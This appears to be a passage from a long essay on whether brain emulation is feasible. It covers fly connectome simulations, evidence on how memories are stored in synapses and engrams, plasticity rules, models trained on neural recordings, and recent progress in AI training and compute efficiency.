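The strongest evidence that wiring matters came from the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Liu modelled 155 of its neurons and tried 400 settings of six unmeasured quantities. The real wiring could hold a bump of activity in 42 per cent of the settings. Two rewirings that kept each neuron's number of connections could not hold one in any setting, and tuning each wiring separately did not fix this. On a memory score where 1 is perfect, the real circuit reached 0.88 and the rewired ones less than 0.29. Milder shuffles scored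 0.70 when they disturbed only the cells that move the bump, and 0.75 when they disturbed only the inhibitory cells.

Liu also tried a shuffle in which neurons could exchange partners only with their five nearest neighbours, which left about half the connections unchanged. The real circuit still stored headings better at every setting where it could hold a bump, so its advantage did not come only from keeping connections between nearby cells. Nobody has independent measurements to constrain the circuit's tuning, so the result might change if its real physiology turned out to be unusual.

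The comparison also depends on how many parameters the modeller can adjust. Liu adjusted only a few, each shared by many neurons. An earlier experiment described in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* trained a separate gain for every neuron. After training, the network with the real wiring held a heading with a typical error of 1.7 degrees. It beat 29 of 30 randomly rewired networks, but only 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones, too few to establish an advantage over them. Even networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring could learn to hold a heading.

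The compass therefore supports premise 3 more strongly if neurons of one type have similar physiology than if every neuron's physiology is finely adjusted. Williams and colleagues' proof about random networks covers the extreme case, in which adjusting enough individual neurons makes almost any wiring do almost anything. The shuffled compasses also worked differently, storing headings on a distorted loop of activity patterns, whereas the real wiring produced a round ring. Someone who checked only the reported heading could easily have missed the difference.

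### One wiring diagram and fifty visual systems

Borrowed tuning failed most clearly in Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model of fly vision. Liu rotated the model's wiring by 180 degrees. With the same physiology, the rotated network computes a rotated version of the original result, so a suitable output layer would make it nearly as accurate. The original had a typical error of 5.25, and the rotated version could reach 5.36. A model that always output zero motion would have an error of 5.77.

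With the original output layer, however, the rotated version had an error of 7.01, much worse than the 5.74 of a network whose connections Liu had actually scrambled. The two came out in this wrong order in all 50 trained versions of the model. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the gap but did not correct the order. A null wiring can evidently fail because it uses parameters trained for another network, even when its connections are good.

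Those 50 versions share the same wiring and learned the same task, so differences between them also show how much the wiring and task leave undetermined. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, silenced the output of the fly's motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells, in each version. This largely destroyed the ability to identify which way a pattern was moving in 40 versions, but two could still do so on at least six of eight film clips. Dhawan then looked for a small set of cell types that could keep the detectors working. A core of 21 types plus up to 15 more was enough in 25 versions but not in the other 25.

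Only 190 of the 400 simulated detectors preferred a direction within 45 degrees of the one their counterparts prefer in living flies. Random preferences would give about 100, so the wiring and the task together make the model more likely to reach the fly's solution but don't guarantee it.

Dhawan also compared the fly model with ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same films. In one illusion, flickering contrast makes flies see motion as reversed, and both kinds of network showed this reversal at some speeds. Neither reproduced another fly illusion, in which a stationary pattern seems to move. So a model can reproduce an animal's illusion without having its wiring. But the ordinary networks differed from the fly model in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connections.

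### Errors in the wiring itself

Different teams and programs reconstruct the same circuit differently, but tests of this kind treat the connectome as the correct wiring. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* compared nine versions of the compass connectome from four flies. Using a different synapse-detection program on the same fly changed the measured wiring about 80 per cent as much as switching between the two most similar flies. A modeller who finds a difference between two connectomes therefore can't assume that the animals differed.

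A compass trained on one fly's wiring held a heading to within about 1.6 degrees, but with another fly's wiring its typical error was between 82 and 92 degrees, where 90 is chance. Readjusting about 30 numbers, one for each cell type, reduced the typical error from 45 degrees to 8 when two versions of the wiring differed only in which weak connections they left out. After readjustment, the error was still 61 degrees when the synapse detector had changed and 57 when the fly had changed.

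Changing every strength in the trained models by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Settings that work with one map may therefore be useless with a corrected version of the same map. A living fly's compass presumably tolerates larger changes, so the models' failure doesn't mean that a copied brain needs wiring accurate to 1 per cent.

### How many of the neurons a task needs

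Researchers can also delete neurons from a connectome and see what the simulation can still do. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) did this with a published simulation that produces a walking rhythm using 4,604 neurons from the fly's nerve cord. Earlier work had reduced it to 148 neurons: one that receives the command to walk, 144 that drive muscles, and three in between. This circuit kept the rhythm in all 32 new tests, each with different random values for the physiology. Removing any one of the three in-between neurons made the circuit fail in all 32 tests, and so did replacing one with its counterpart from the other side of the body.

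In this model, three particular cells are necessary for the rhythm, and more than 4,400 others are not. But which cells are needed depends on the test. The original test measured how strong the rhythm was in the active motor neurons. When the researchers used an easier test, requiring only that at least half as many motor neurons oscillate as in the full model, their search selected a largely different set of intermediate neurons, and the two solutions shared only three of 11.

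Mahdavi and colleagues then applied the method to a model of the male fly's whole brain and nerve cord. They used a search to choose 62,844 of the 157,670 intermediate neurons to remove, and the model lost less than 1 per cent of the motor response. Removing the same number at random lost 73 per cent. At its most extreme, the search kept only 93 of these neurons, but the response was then only about half right. The fly presumably uses many of the deleted neurons for other things, since they tested only one response, to stimulating all the senses at once.

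This is unlikely to provide a shortcut to premise 2, because the researchers needed the complete map to discover which neurons they could delete, and a copy of the whole animal would need the neurons for every task.

### What the wiring fixes and what it leaves open

Wiring largely fixes a computation if the circuit works across a wide range of plausible physiology and stops working when it is rewired, even after retuning. The compass comes close to meeting this standard, at least when neurons of the same type have similar properties. The separation of reward from punishment meets it in the tests done so far. In both cases, the connectome shows a structure that directly matches the task. A ring of cells represents the circle of headings, and separate pathways handle reward and punishment.

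Other computations depend much more on what the map leaves out. The same visual wiring supports many ways of detecting motion, and the Kenyon cells' measured output connections can help or hurt performance, depending on how excitable one subtype is. Premise 3 is therefore true only for some circuits and at some levels of detail. The hardware argument requires it to be true of a whole brain, and the only known way to tell whether it holds for a given circuit is to vary the physiology or measure it. Faster computers help with varying it, since Liu's tests required thousands of simulations. They could not settle the dispute about the Kenyon cells, which depended on how many of those cells respond to a smell in a living fly.

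## Whether memory and learning can be read from structure

The fly models' best predictions are of behaviour that flies don't have to learn. A copy of a particular brain would also need what that brain has learned, and modellers can't fill this in from other members of the species, because the others learned different things. The copy would also need a way to keep learning, which is a separate requirement, because a map could record every memory a person has without showing how the person's synapses change when something new happens.

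"Structure" also has a narrow sense, the wiring diagram alone, and a broad sense, every physical feature that stays in place when activity stops. The broad sense includes the size of each synapse, the receptors and ion channels in each membrane, and chemical marks on a cell's DNA. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) uses the broad sense and counts even lasting changes to single proteins as structural.

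### Memories that survive when activity stops

A memory could in principle consist of ongoing activity, with groups of neurons keeping one another firing for as long as the memory lasts. Stopping the activity would then erase the memory. Surgeons come close to this when they cool a patient and stop the circulation to repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart. *Cerebral protection*, by Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew, reports that the brain's electrical activity falls silent at 17.8 °C on average, although silencing it in more than 95 per cent of patients took cooling to 12.7 °C.

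Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to 45 people with mentally demanding jobs who had had this operation. Twenty-nine replied. Their circulation had been stopped for 17 to 54 minutes, 27 on average. Each patient, and someone who knew the patient well, compared the patient's abilities before and after surgery on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 3 ("not much change") to 5 (much improved). The average score was 3.01 from the patients and 3.00 from the others. Memory scores were also close to 3.

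This is a crude measure, and people who had fared badly may have been less likely to reply. Hughes and colleagues describe a later trial in which formal tests found a decline in at least one mental ability in about 40 per cent of patients, even after short stoppages. Cooling also doesn't always silence the brain completely. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports slow brain waves during the stoppage in three of the nine patients with usable recordings. Still, patients and their families would notice a general loss of long-term memory, and the questionnaires show no sign of one. Long-term memories therefore don't seem to need continuous activity. The review *Structural brain preservation* acknowledges that short-term memories may well need it.

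In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) soaked slices of mouse hippocampus in chemicals that prevent ice, cooled them in liquid nitrogen until the water in them became a glass, and kept them that way for up to seven days. At that temperature, molecules stop moving around, and electrical activity stops too. After rewarming, the neurons fired and the synapses worked, although some responses were weaker than in fresh slices.

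A slice has no memory that anyone can test, so this experiment shows only that the tissue can restart. The evidence that a memory can survive such treatment comes from *C. elegans*. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that kept a learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them, but notes that one of its authors ran the experiment and that no independent group has replicated it.

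### Estimating a synapse's strength from its size

If memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, a map can capture them only if strength is visible in a synapse's structure. The two-neuron circuit with twenty synapses in each direction showed that counting synapses is not enough. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (Holler and colleagues, 2021) measured the strength and size of the same synapses to test whether size indicates strength. *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, gives the details.

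The researchers inserted electrodes into pairs of neighbouring pyramidal cells in living slices of mouse cortex. They made one cell spike, typically a hundred times or more, and measured the small rise in voltage that each spike caused in the other. They also filled both cells with a dye, used a light microscope to find every place where the two seemed to touch, and examined each place with an electron microscope. Most of these places were not synapses. At those that were, the researchers measured the area of the postsynaptic density, a dark patch of receptors and other proteins on the receiving side.

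Holler and colleagues recorded from 59 connected pairs of neurons, but only ten pairs met their standards for both the recording and the anatomy. These ten pairs had 16 synapses in total, and their average responses ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 millivolts. The total area of a pair's synapses correlated with its response at 0.73, and Holler and colleagues concluded that a synapse's strength rises in proportion to its size. They also found that a synapse has on average at least 2.7 sites for releasing transmitter, whereas neuroscientists had commonly assumed one.

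This is the best direct evidence that an electron microscope can show how strong a synapse is, but with only ten pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The ten pairs also had stronger responses than the 38 others that Schuhknecht analysed, and all the synapses joined excitatory cells of a single type. A modeller who set the strength of every synapse in a brain from its size would probably do much better than one who used synapse counts, but would still get many individual synapses badly wrong.

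Learning probably changes the sizes of synapses too. Dendritic spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit, grow when experimenters strengthen the synapse by repeated stimulation, according to *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*. But the size of a synapse doesn't show what it is for. The National Eye Institute's *New approach reveals structure and function of individual synapses* reports that neurons joined by larger synapses did not respond more similarly.

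### Finding the cells of a memory

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. Since 2012 they have been able to label some of its cells while an animal learns and switch those cells on later. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes how researchers engineer mice so that recently active neurons make a protein that lets light trigger them. A drug in the mice's food prevents neurons from making the protein. The researchers withdraw the drug, give the mice electric shocks in one box, and put the drug back in the food. The next day they place the mice in a different, harmless box and shine light into the hippocampus. The mice freeze, as frightened mice do. Mice given the same procedure without shocks do not freeze, so the light must be activating something specific to the frightening experience.

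*Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, a 2026 paper, reports that light brought back the fear only if the labelled cells had been active during the shock or while the mouse was freezing. Activating cells that had been active just before the shock did not bring it back. A memory trace can also remain after the animal can no longer recall the memory. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that mice trained at 17 days old had forgotten the experience by day 63, but froze when light activated the cells labelled in infancy.

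Something about these cells or their connections must therefore have persisted for weeks. These experiments don't show what it was, because the experimenter only has to make the cells fire, and the rest of the mouse's brain then recalls the memory. The experiments also depend on labels added during learning, which an ordinary preserved brain would not have. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* found cells belonging to one memory in many regions, so a map of the hippocampus alone would miss much of that memory.

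Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, looked for the physical difference. They gave neurons active during fear training a label visible under an electron microscope, and a week later imaged blocks of tissue with about 200,000 synapses each. The labelled cells had about as many synapses as their unlabelled neighbours, but their axons had more multisynaptic boutons, which are swellings that each contact several spines at once. The labelled cells were not much more likely to connect with one another than with other cells, although the popular Hebbian theory predicts that neurons active together strengthen the connections among themselves.

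Other results conflict with this. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* cites repeated imaging of the same pathway in living mice, which showed that future engram cells were already preferentially connected before training and that learning added new synapses between them. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found fewer complex boutons after fear training.

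In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026), Yu-Ju Lin, Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues put trained mice into artificial hibernation to test which synapses mice can lose without losing a memory. The mice lost more than half of the synapses in the hippocampus, and large spines were as likely to disappear as small ones, according to GEN's *Long-Term Memory Loss Secrets Revealed with Artificial Hibernation*. After waking, the mice remembered their training as well as before. Clusters of synapses between engram cells survived more often than other synapses, as did spines on multisynaptic boutons.

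*Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), an announcement from WPI-IIIS, one of the institutes involved, overstates this result by presenting it as proof that memory depends on the arrangement of synapses and not on their individual strengths. Lin told GEN that the team had "not yet proven a causal link" between the clusters and memory. Many spines also grew back in their old places, so the waking mice may have been using restored synapses. In that case, something other than the spines must have recorded where they belonged. Either way, a connectome made during hibernation would lack billions of synapses, many of which the animal could regrow, and a simulation built from it might lack memories the mouse still has.

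No study so far has read a memory from structure. These studies all compare cells that took part in learning with cells that did not, which is much easier than working out what an animal learned. Koene (2025) presented Uytiepo and colleagues' paper as part of the Memory Decoding Challenge, which asks scientists to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. One way to meet the challenge would be to train some mice to turn left in a maze and others to turn right, then have somebody who sees only the maps identify which way each mouse was trained to turn. With 20 mice, the chance of guessing them all correctly would be about one in a million.

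### Changes in excitability and in the cell nucleus

Learning also changes how easily a whole neuron fires. A week after training, the labelled neurons in Uytiepo and colleagues' mice needed more current to fire than their neighbours. Neither a wiring diagram nor the sizes of the synapses would show this.

Changes in the nucleus can last even longer. *Learning induces persistent chromatin loops underlying robust gene expression during memory recall*, a 2025 preprint, proposes that learning leaves lasting loops in chromatin, the packaged form of DNA, and that these loops help the cell activate the right genes when the memory is recalled. Neuroscience News' *Epigenetics Unlocks Secrets of Memory Formation* describes experiments in which loosening the chromatin of some neurons made them more excitable. Neuroscience News' *Brain Uses Molecular Timers to Decide What We Remember* covers three gene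 regulators that mice need to keep a memory but not to form it.

A molecule can be necessary for keeping a memory without storing any of it, for example by maintaining the synapses that do. There is also reason to doubt that a cell's excitability or chromatin holds most of what a brain knows, because a neuron with 5,000 synapses has 5,000 strengths to adjust separately, but only one nucleus and far fewer settings for its excitability. These settings could still matter a great deal. Williams and colleagues' artificial network learned seven tasks with frozen random connections by changing only one number per unit, so a copy with perfect synapses but the wrong excitability might behave quite differently from the original.

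### What neuroscientists believe

According to a 2016 review, there is "a clear consensus" that memories are stored in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues checked this in 2024 by surveying researchers who had published on engrams and related subjects, and people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. They received 33 replies from the first group (a 12 per cent response rate) and 279 from the second (7 per cent). Not everyone answered every question.

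| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could one in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, molecules included? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that an ideally preserved brain retains enough information to decode some long-term memories? | median 41% |
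| How likely is it that one could emulate the brain, memories included, from its structure and recordings of other animals of its species? | median 40% |
| The same, with recordings from the animal itself before it died? | median 62% |

Answers to the third question clustered around 75 per cent and 10 per cent, a split that the median does not show. The engram researchers were less optimistic than the others, with a median of 30 per cent against 50, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. There was also little agreement on how much detail would be needed to read a memory, though most respondents thought it would include the types and positions of at least some individual molecules.

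The first two answers can be consistent, because someone can believe that synapses store memories and still doubt that anyone could interpret them without observing the brain's activity. Recordings of changing activity might be needed, according to 46.5 per cent of respondents. Having recordings from the same animal raised respondents' median estimate of the chance of a successful emulation from 40 to 62 per cent.

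These are opinions about technology that doesn't exist, from the small fraction of people who replied, but they are still informative about the strong claim. The median respondent gave even odds that somebody would emulate *C. elegans* by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Ordinary computers can already run a detailed model of the worm's 302 neurons, so people who expect to wait until 2045 presumably think something other than computing power is missing.

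### Why a copy also needs the rule for learning

A plasticity rule specifies how a synapse changes with activity. One of the best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which Henry Markram helped to discover in the 1990s. If the sending neuron spikes just before the receiving one, it may have helped to cause the second spike, and the synapse gets stronger. If it spikes just after, the synapse gets weaker. For two spikes separated by a time Δt, a common version is:

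Δw = +A₊·e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending neuron spikes first

Δw = −A₋·e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving neuron spikes first

Here w is the synapse's strength, A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and τ sets how close together the spikes must be.

Suppose a neuron that responds to a tone connects to one that makes an animal freeze. The connection has a strength of 0.2 and needs 0.5 to trigger freezing on its own. In training, a shock makes the freezing neuron spike 10 milliseconds after each tone. If A₊ is 0.06 and τ is 20 milliseconds, each pairing adds 0.06 × e^(−0.5), or 0.036. After nine pairings the tone alone is enough. Now compare four copies of this circuit, all with the correct starting strength:

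| Rule in the copy | Strength after ten pairings | Does the tone alone cause freezing? |
|---|---|---|
| The original rule | 0.56 | yes |
| τ of 5 milliseconds instead of 20 | 0.28 | no |
| No plasticity | 0.20 | no |
| Strengthening and weakening swapped | 0 | no |

Before training, all four copies respond identically to the tone and to the shock, and a perfect map of the synapse would be the same for each. A copy with the wrong learning rule can therefore pass every short test and then fail to learn, or learn something else. The second copy would learn the association, but only after 37 pairings.

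A wrong rule can also erase memories already stored in the copy. Suppose both neurons in the trained circuit spike twice a second at random, and the modeller sets A₋ to 0.066 when it should equal A₊. Strengthening and weakening no longer cancel out, and the connection weakens by about 0.0005 per second on average. After a little over two minutes the tone no longer causes freezing, and after twenty minutes the connection is gone. Real synapses change more slowly and have stabilizing mechanisms, but the copy would need the rules for those mechanisms too.

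Most whole-brain models avoid the problem by leaving out lasting plasticity. It is absent from Shiu and colleagues' fly brain, Minnick and colleagues' version with a nerve cord, the mouse cortex on Fugaku and CerebroSim. OpenWorm's simulated worm cannot learn. Izhikevich's 2005 program regenerated its synapses at every step, so it could not store learned changes. The synapses in IBM's 2009 simulation did change with activity, but its wiring was statistical, so it could not continue a particular animal's learning. Zanichelli and colleagues list plasticity rules among the features whose importance for a faithful emulation is still uncertain.

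A single image can't show how a synapse will change, because synapses that follow different learning rules may look alike. But members of a species probably share most of their learning rules, unlike their memories, so researchers could measure the rules in other animals and apply them to the preserved brain. Bostrom hoped in 1998 that there would be only two or three rules. There are probably more, since different types of synapse follow different rules and many change only when a neuromodulator such as dopamine is present. Molecular labels might show which rule each synapse follows, once experiments on living tissue have established which labels go with which rules.

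Results from German and colleagues' slices suggest that the machinery for learning is itself structural in the broad sense, because synapses could still strengthen after the slices had spent days in a glassy state. A burst of stimulation raised responses in one pathway to 138 per cent of their starting level, compared with 158 per cent in fresh slices, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How much structure the weak claim needs

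The weak claim assumes complete data about the brain, but for long-term memory those data probably needn't include the brain's activity at a given moment. A copy made from a preserved brain would lack the original voltages, which could matter, because the starting state decided the outcome in the two-neuron circuit that chooses between its inputs. But in deep-cooling surgery, patients' brains restart after their activity has largely or wholly stopped, and the patients are still themselves.

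However, surgery and vitrification preserve structure in the broad sense, so they can't show that the wiring diagram would be enough. A revived brain still has all its molecules, which follow the laws of chemistry on their own. To emulate a brain, a programmer has to measure the relevant molecules, or infer their effects, and supply the rules by which they act. The most useful hypothesis for brain emulation, which lies between the two senses of structure, is that connections, synapse sizes and cell types are enough when combined with rules measured in other animals. Holler and colleagues' result makes this more plausible for one kind of synapse. The changes in excitability that Uytiepo and colleagues found count against it, unless researchers learn to infer them from features visible under a microscope.

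If that hypothesis fails, the weak claim could still be true with more of the chemistry included, but it would be much harder to use in practice. Somebody would have to measure the chemistry of every synapse, and tracking small molecules throughout the brain would take millions of today's fastest supercomputers.

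## Training networks as another way for hardware to yield algorithms

A modeller can let a computer search for workable values for the numbers that a wiring diagram leaves out, instead of measuring them. Training a network in this way takes a lot of computing power but doesn't require anyone to understand the result. The hardware argument could therefore still hold, because faster machines might find an algorithm that nobody can copy from a brain.

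The circuit of two mutually inhibiting neurons is simple enough to train by hand. While both neurons are active, it multiplies the difference between its inputs by 1/(1 − w), where w is the strength of the inhibition. If w starts at 0.2, the factor is 1.25. A modeller who wants a factor of 2 can use a program that raises w whenever the output difference is too small. The program will settle at w = 0.5 without anyone having to measure a synapse.

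Suppose the modeller wants the neuron with the larger input to silence the other. If the inputs are 1.1 and 1.0 and both neurons start from rest, any w above about 0.91 achieves this. Training might stop at 0.95 even if the animal's own value is 2. Both circuits pass the test, but the algorithm that training found differs from the animal's, because a head start can let the weaker input win only in the animal's circuit.

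Some researchers train networks to reproduce the recorded activity of real neurons, which should bring the result closer to the animal's algorithm. Others train networks to perform tasks, usually without data from brains.

### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They used eight of the mice to train a "core", a network that turns video into a set of visual features. They then froze the core and, to model a new mouse, fitted only the parts that differ between animals, such as which features each neuron responds to.

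The model's score was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the model scored above 0.65 for the typical neuron, which means it explained roughly 42 per cent of the predictable variation. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

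The model also predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training, such as drifting stripes and flashing dots. For the 11 per cent of neurons most sharply tuned to the angle of an edge, the model's estimate of each neuron's preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

With such a model, researchers can run experiments that would take too long with a live mouse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images for each neuron, but notes that its conclusions rely heavily on predicted responses. The models' results can also differ systematically from those of older methods. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that its model tended to place the part of the scene a neuron responds to closer to the centre of the screen than an older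 method did, although the error may lie in the older method.

Wang and colleagues' model, however accurate, is a simulation in the strict sense. It calculates each neuron's response from the shared visual features, with no connections between the neurons. Deleting half the neurons from the model would not change how the rest respond, whereas in a mouse the rest would lose many of their inputs. The model also covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that were passively watching a screen.

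### Forecasting what a brain will do next

Predicting how a brain's activity will continue is harder than predicting how it will respond to a known video. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of the harder task, based on a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish. A model receives a stretch of the fish's brain activity and must forecast every neuron's activity over the next half minute.

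Most of the models tested beat trivial forecasts on average. But when the models received only a few seconds of earlier activity, just 53 of 120 runs were more accurate at the end of the half minute than a lookup table of each neuron's average response to what the fish was seeing. When the models received several minutes of activity, one that forecast each neuron from its own past alone did about as well as those that could also use the other neurons. That model isn't an emulation of the brain, even if its forecasts are accurate, because it ignores every connection between neurons.

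Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, which probably helps the fish learn and remember. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error a perfect model could remove, because brains are partly random and the recording doesn't capture influences such as smells and neuromodulators.

Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, trained networks to predict the activity of *C. elegans* one time step ahead. The error fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from ten hours of recordings to a hundred would lower it only as much as going from one hour to ten. Predicting a single step is also an easy test, because activity usually changes little between steps and a forecast of no change may already do well.

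The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University plans a much larger project in humans, which would train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging collected from roughly 100 people over five years. The scanners will measure blood oxygen and the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. As with the Digital Twin Brain, a model could predict these signals well and still be wrong about nearly every neuron.

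### Accurate forecasts from the wrong mechanism

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model of a real brain has the right mechanism, because they don't know what that mechanism is. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, avoided this problem by using a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. They modelled 36 of its neural units, which help turn what the fish sees into swimming and turning. A language model wrote programs to forecast the units' activity and improved them over hundreds of attempts.

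On familiar stimuli, the best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods. But it did much worse when the simulated fish saw a pattern of movement that the researchers had left out of the training data. It also had the causes wrong, because the units in one group mostly drove one another in the program, whereas in the simulated fish they get their signals from an earlier stage of visual processing.

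The researchers then repeated the search with hints about the circuit's structure, including which units connect but not how strongly. The best program from this search did far better on the unfamiliar pattern. It also recovered which connections excite, which inhibit, and their relative strengths. Its error in how the units influence one another was more than 30 times smaller. This is good evidence for combining a connectome with training, although the circuit was tiny and the researchers could observe all of it without noise.

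They also found that ranking models by forecasting accuracy alone can reject the correct one. When they withheld the sensory input from a model with the fish's true circuit, it forecast the fish's neural activity less accurately than a simple average of recent activity did. The model produced no activity without input, while the recorded activity continued because the fish could still see.

Recordings of undisturbed activity often fit many different mechanisms. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to test models on how a brain responds when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off. Randi and colleagues recorded such responses in the worm, but no comparable set exists for a mouse's whole brain.

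### Whether larger models predict better

If computing power limited these models, larger networks should make better predictions. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, tested this with recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. They trained networks with between 1 million and 300 million adjustable parameters. One task was to forecast the next second of activity from the previous second:

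| Parameters | Recording sessions | Correlation between forecast and recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 323 | 0.18 |
| 5 million | 8 | 0.18 |
| 5 million | 323 | 0.22 |
| 20 million | 323 | 0.23 |
| 80 million | 323 | 0.25 |
| 300 million | 323 | 0.25 |

Going from 80 million parameters to 300 million made almost no difference on any of the tasks that involved predicting neural activity. Adding recordings kept helping, so Willeke and colleagues concluded that data, rather than computing power, limit current models. These correlations include the noise in single recordings, so they aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' scores. Park and colleagues describe the same pattern in other studies that trained large networks on neural data.

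More hours of similar recordings may not help much either. *iBrain* (2026) reports that 14 times as much data raised the share of variation explained on one test from 88 to only 91 per cent, possibly because recordings from the same animal repeat much of the same information. *BrainWideBench* (2026) cites differences between animals and sessions as a reason neural data do not scale as simply as text. Willeke and colleagues hope that richer recordings will eventually produce sudden new abilities, as larger datasets seem to have done for language models, but nobody has seen this happen in a model of a brain.

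Fitting networks to recordings is therefore still limited by the shortage of data. A faster computer can fit a larger network to recordings from the same mice, but the predictions barely improve.

### Learning rules, initial structure and the size of the genome

Training on tasks requires no recordings. Bostrom's plan to raise a network like a child called for learning rules, an initial architecture, and a rich stream of sensory input. He thought cameras and microphones could easily provide the input. He worried more about the architecture, because the plan would be much harder if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit.

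He gave several reasons to doubt that it does. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, as one would expect if it were a general-purpose learner.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador added an argument from the size of the genome in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. To specify the target of one synapse among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is roughly 10^11. At 5,000 synapses per neuron, listing the whole wiring diagram would take

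10^11 × 5,000 × 37 = about 2 × 10^16 bits

Listing the human brain's connections would take about three million times as much information as the human genome can hold, so human genes must instead contain rules for growing a brain. The genome of *C. elegans*, by contrast, could list the worm's synapses thousands of times over.

The recipe for a newborn's brain fits in less than a gigabyte, which seems to help the hardware argument, but the calculation only rules out a list of arbitrary connections. A short rule can generate a lot of regular wiring, such as the several hundred nearly identical columns of the fly's optic lobe, so the adult connections missing from the genome need not all come from learning.

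Zador himself emphasized how much is inborn. Many animals behave competently soon after birth, before they have had time to learn much, so evolution must have found circuits that already work. Less than a gigabyte is still more than enough to encode such circuits, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find them. A computer that had to repeat that search could need far more power than one that only ran the resulting circuits.

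### What training has achieved without a brain to copy

Without copying from brain scans, engineers have found an architecture and a learning rule that work well. The usual architecture for language models, the transformer, is a stack of nearly identical layers that a programmer can describe in a few hundred lines of code. Before training, its connection strengths, or weights, are random and its output is gibberish. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems whose answers a program can check.

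The architecture stays the same throughout, so the procedure the network uses to translate a sentence or fix a program must be in the weights, just as the procedure for Donkey Kong was in the game's memory. Nobody writes the weights, and researchers can so far explain only some of what they do.

Bostrom wrongly expected neuroscientists to supply a replacement for backpropagation, the standard learning rule in 1998. Backpropagation works out how much each weight in a network contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Engineers kept backpropagation and ran it on far larger machines, without needing the brain's own learning rules.

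METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

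None of the leading systems copies a brain's wiring. Their success is strong evidence that large amounts of computing can produce useful algorithms that nobody designed or fully understands. It is much weaker evidence that these are the brain's algorithms, because different algorithms can produce the same answer. Besides computing power, the systems relied on training text that contains the results of centuries of human thinking, which a network without that text would have had to discover for itself.

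### Whether better methods come with better hardware

AI has also improved because people found better ways to train networks. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. But they attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to the growth in computing power.

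Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some better methods save a larger proportion of computing at larger scales, whereas such estimates usually assume that the proportion is constant. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but their experiments on small networks, together with published results, could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest appeared only in large networks, mainly because transformers replaced an older design called the LSTM. Once they allowed for scale, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

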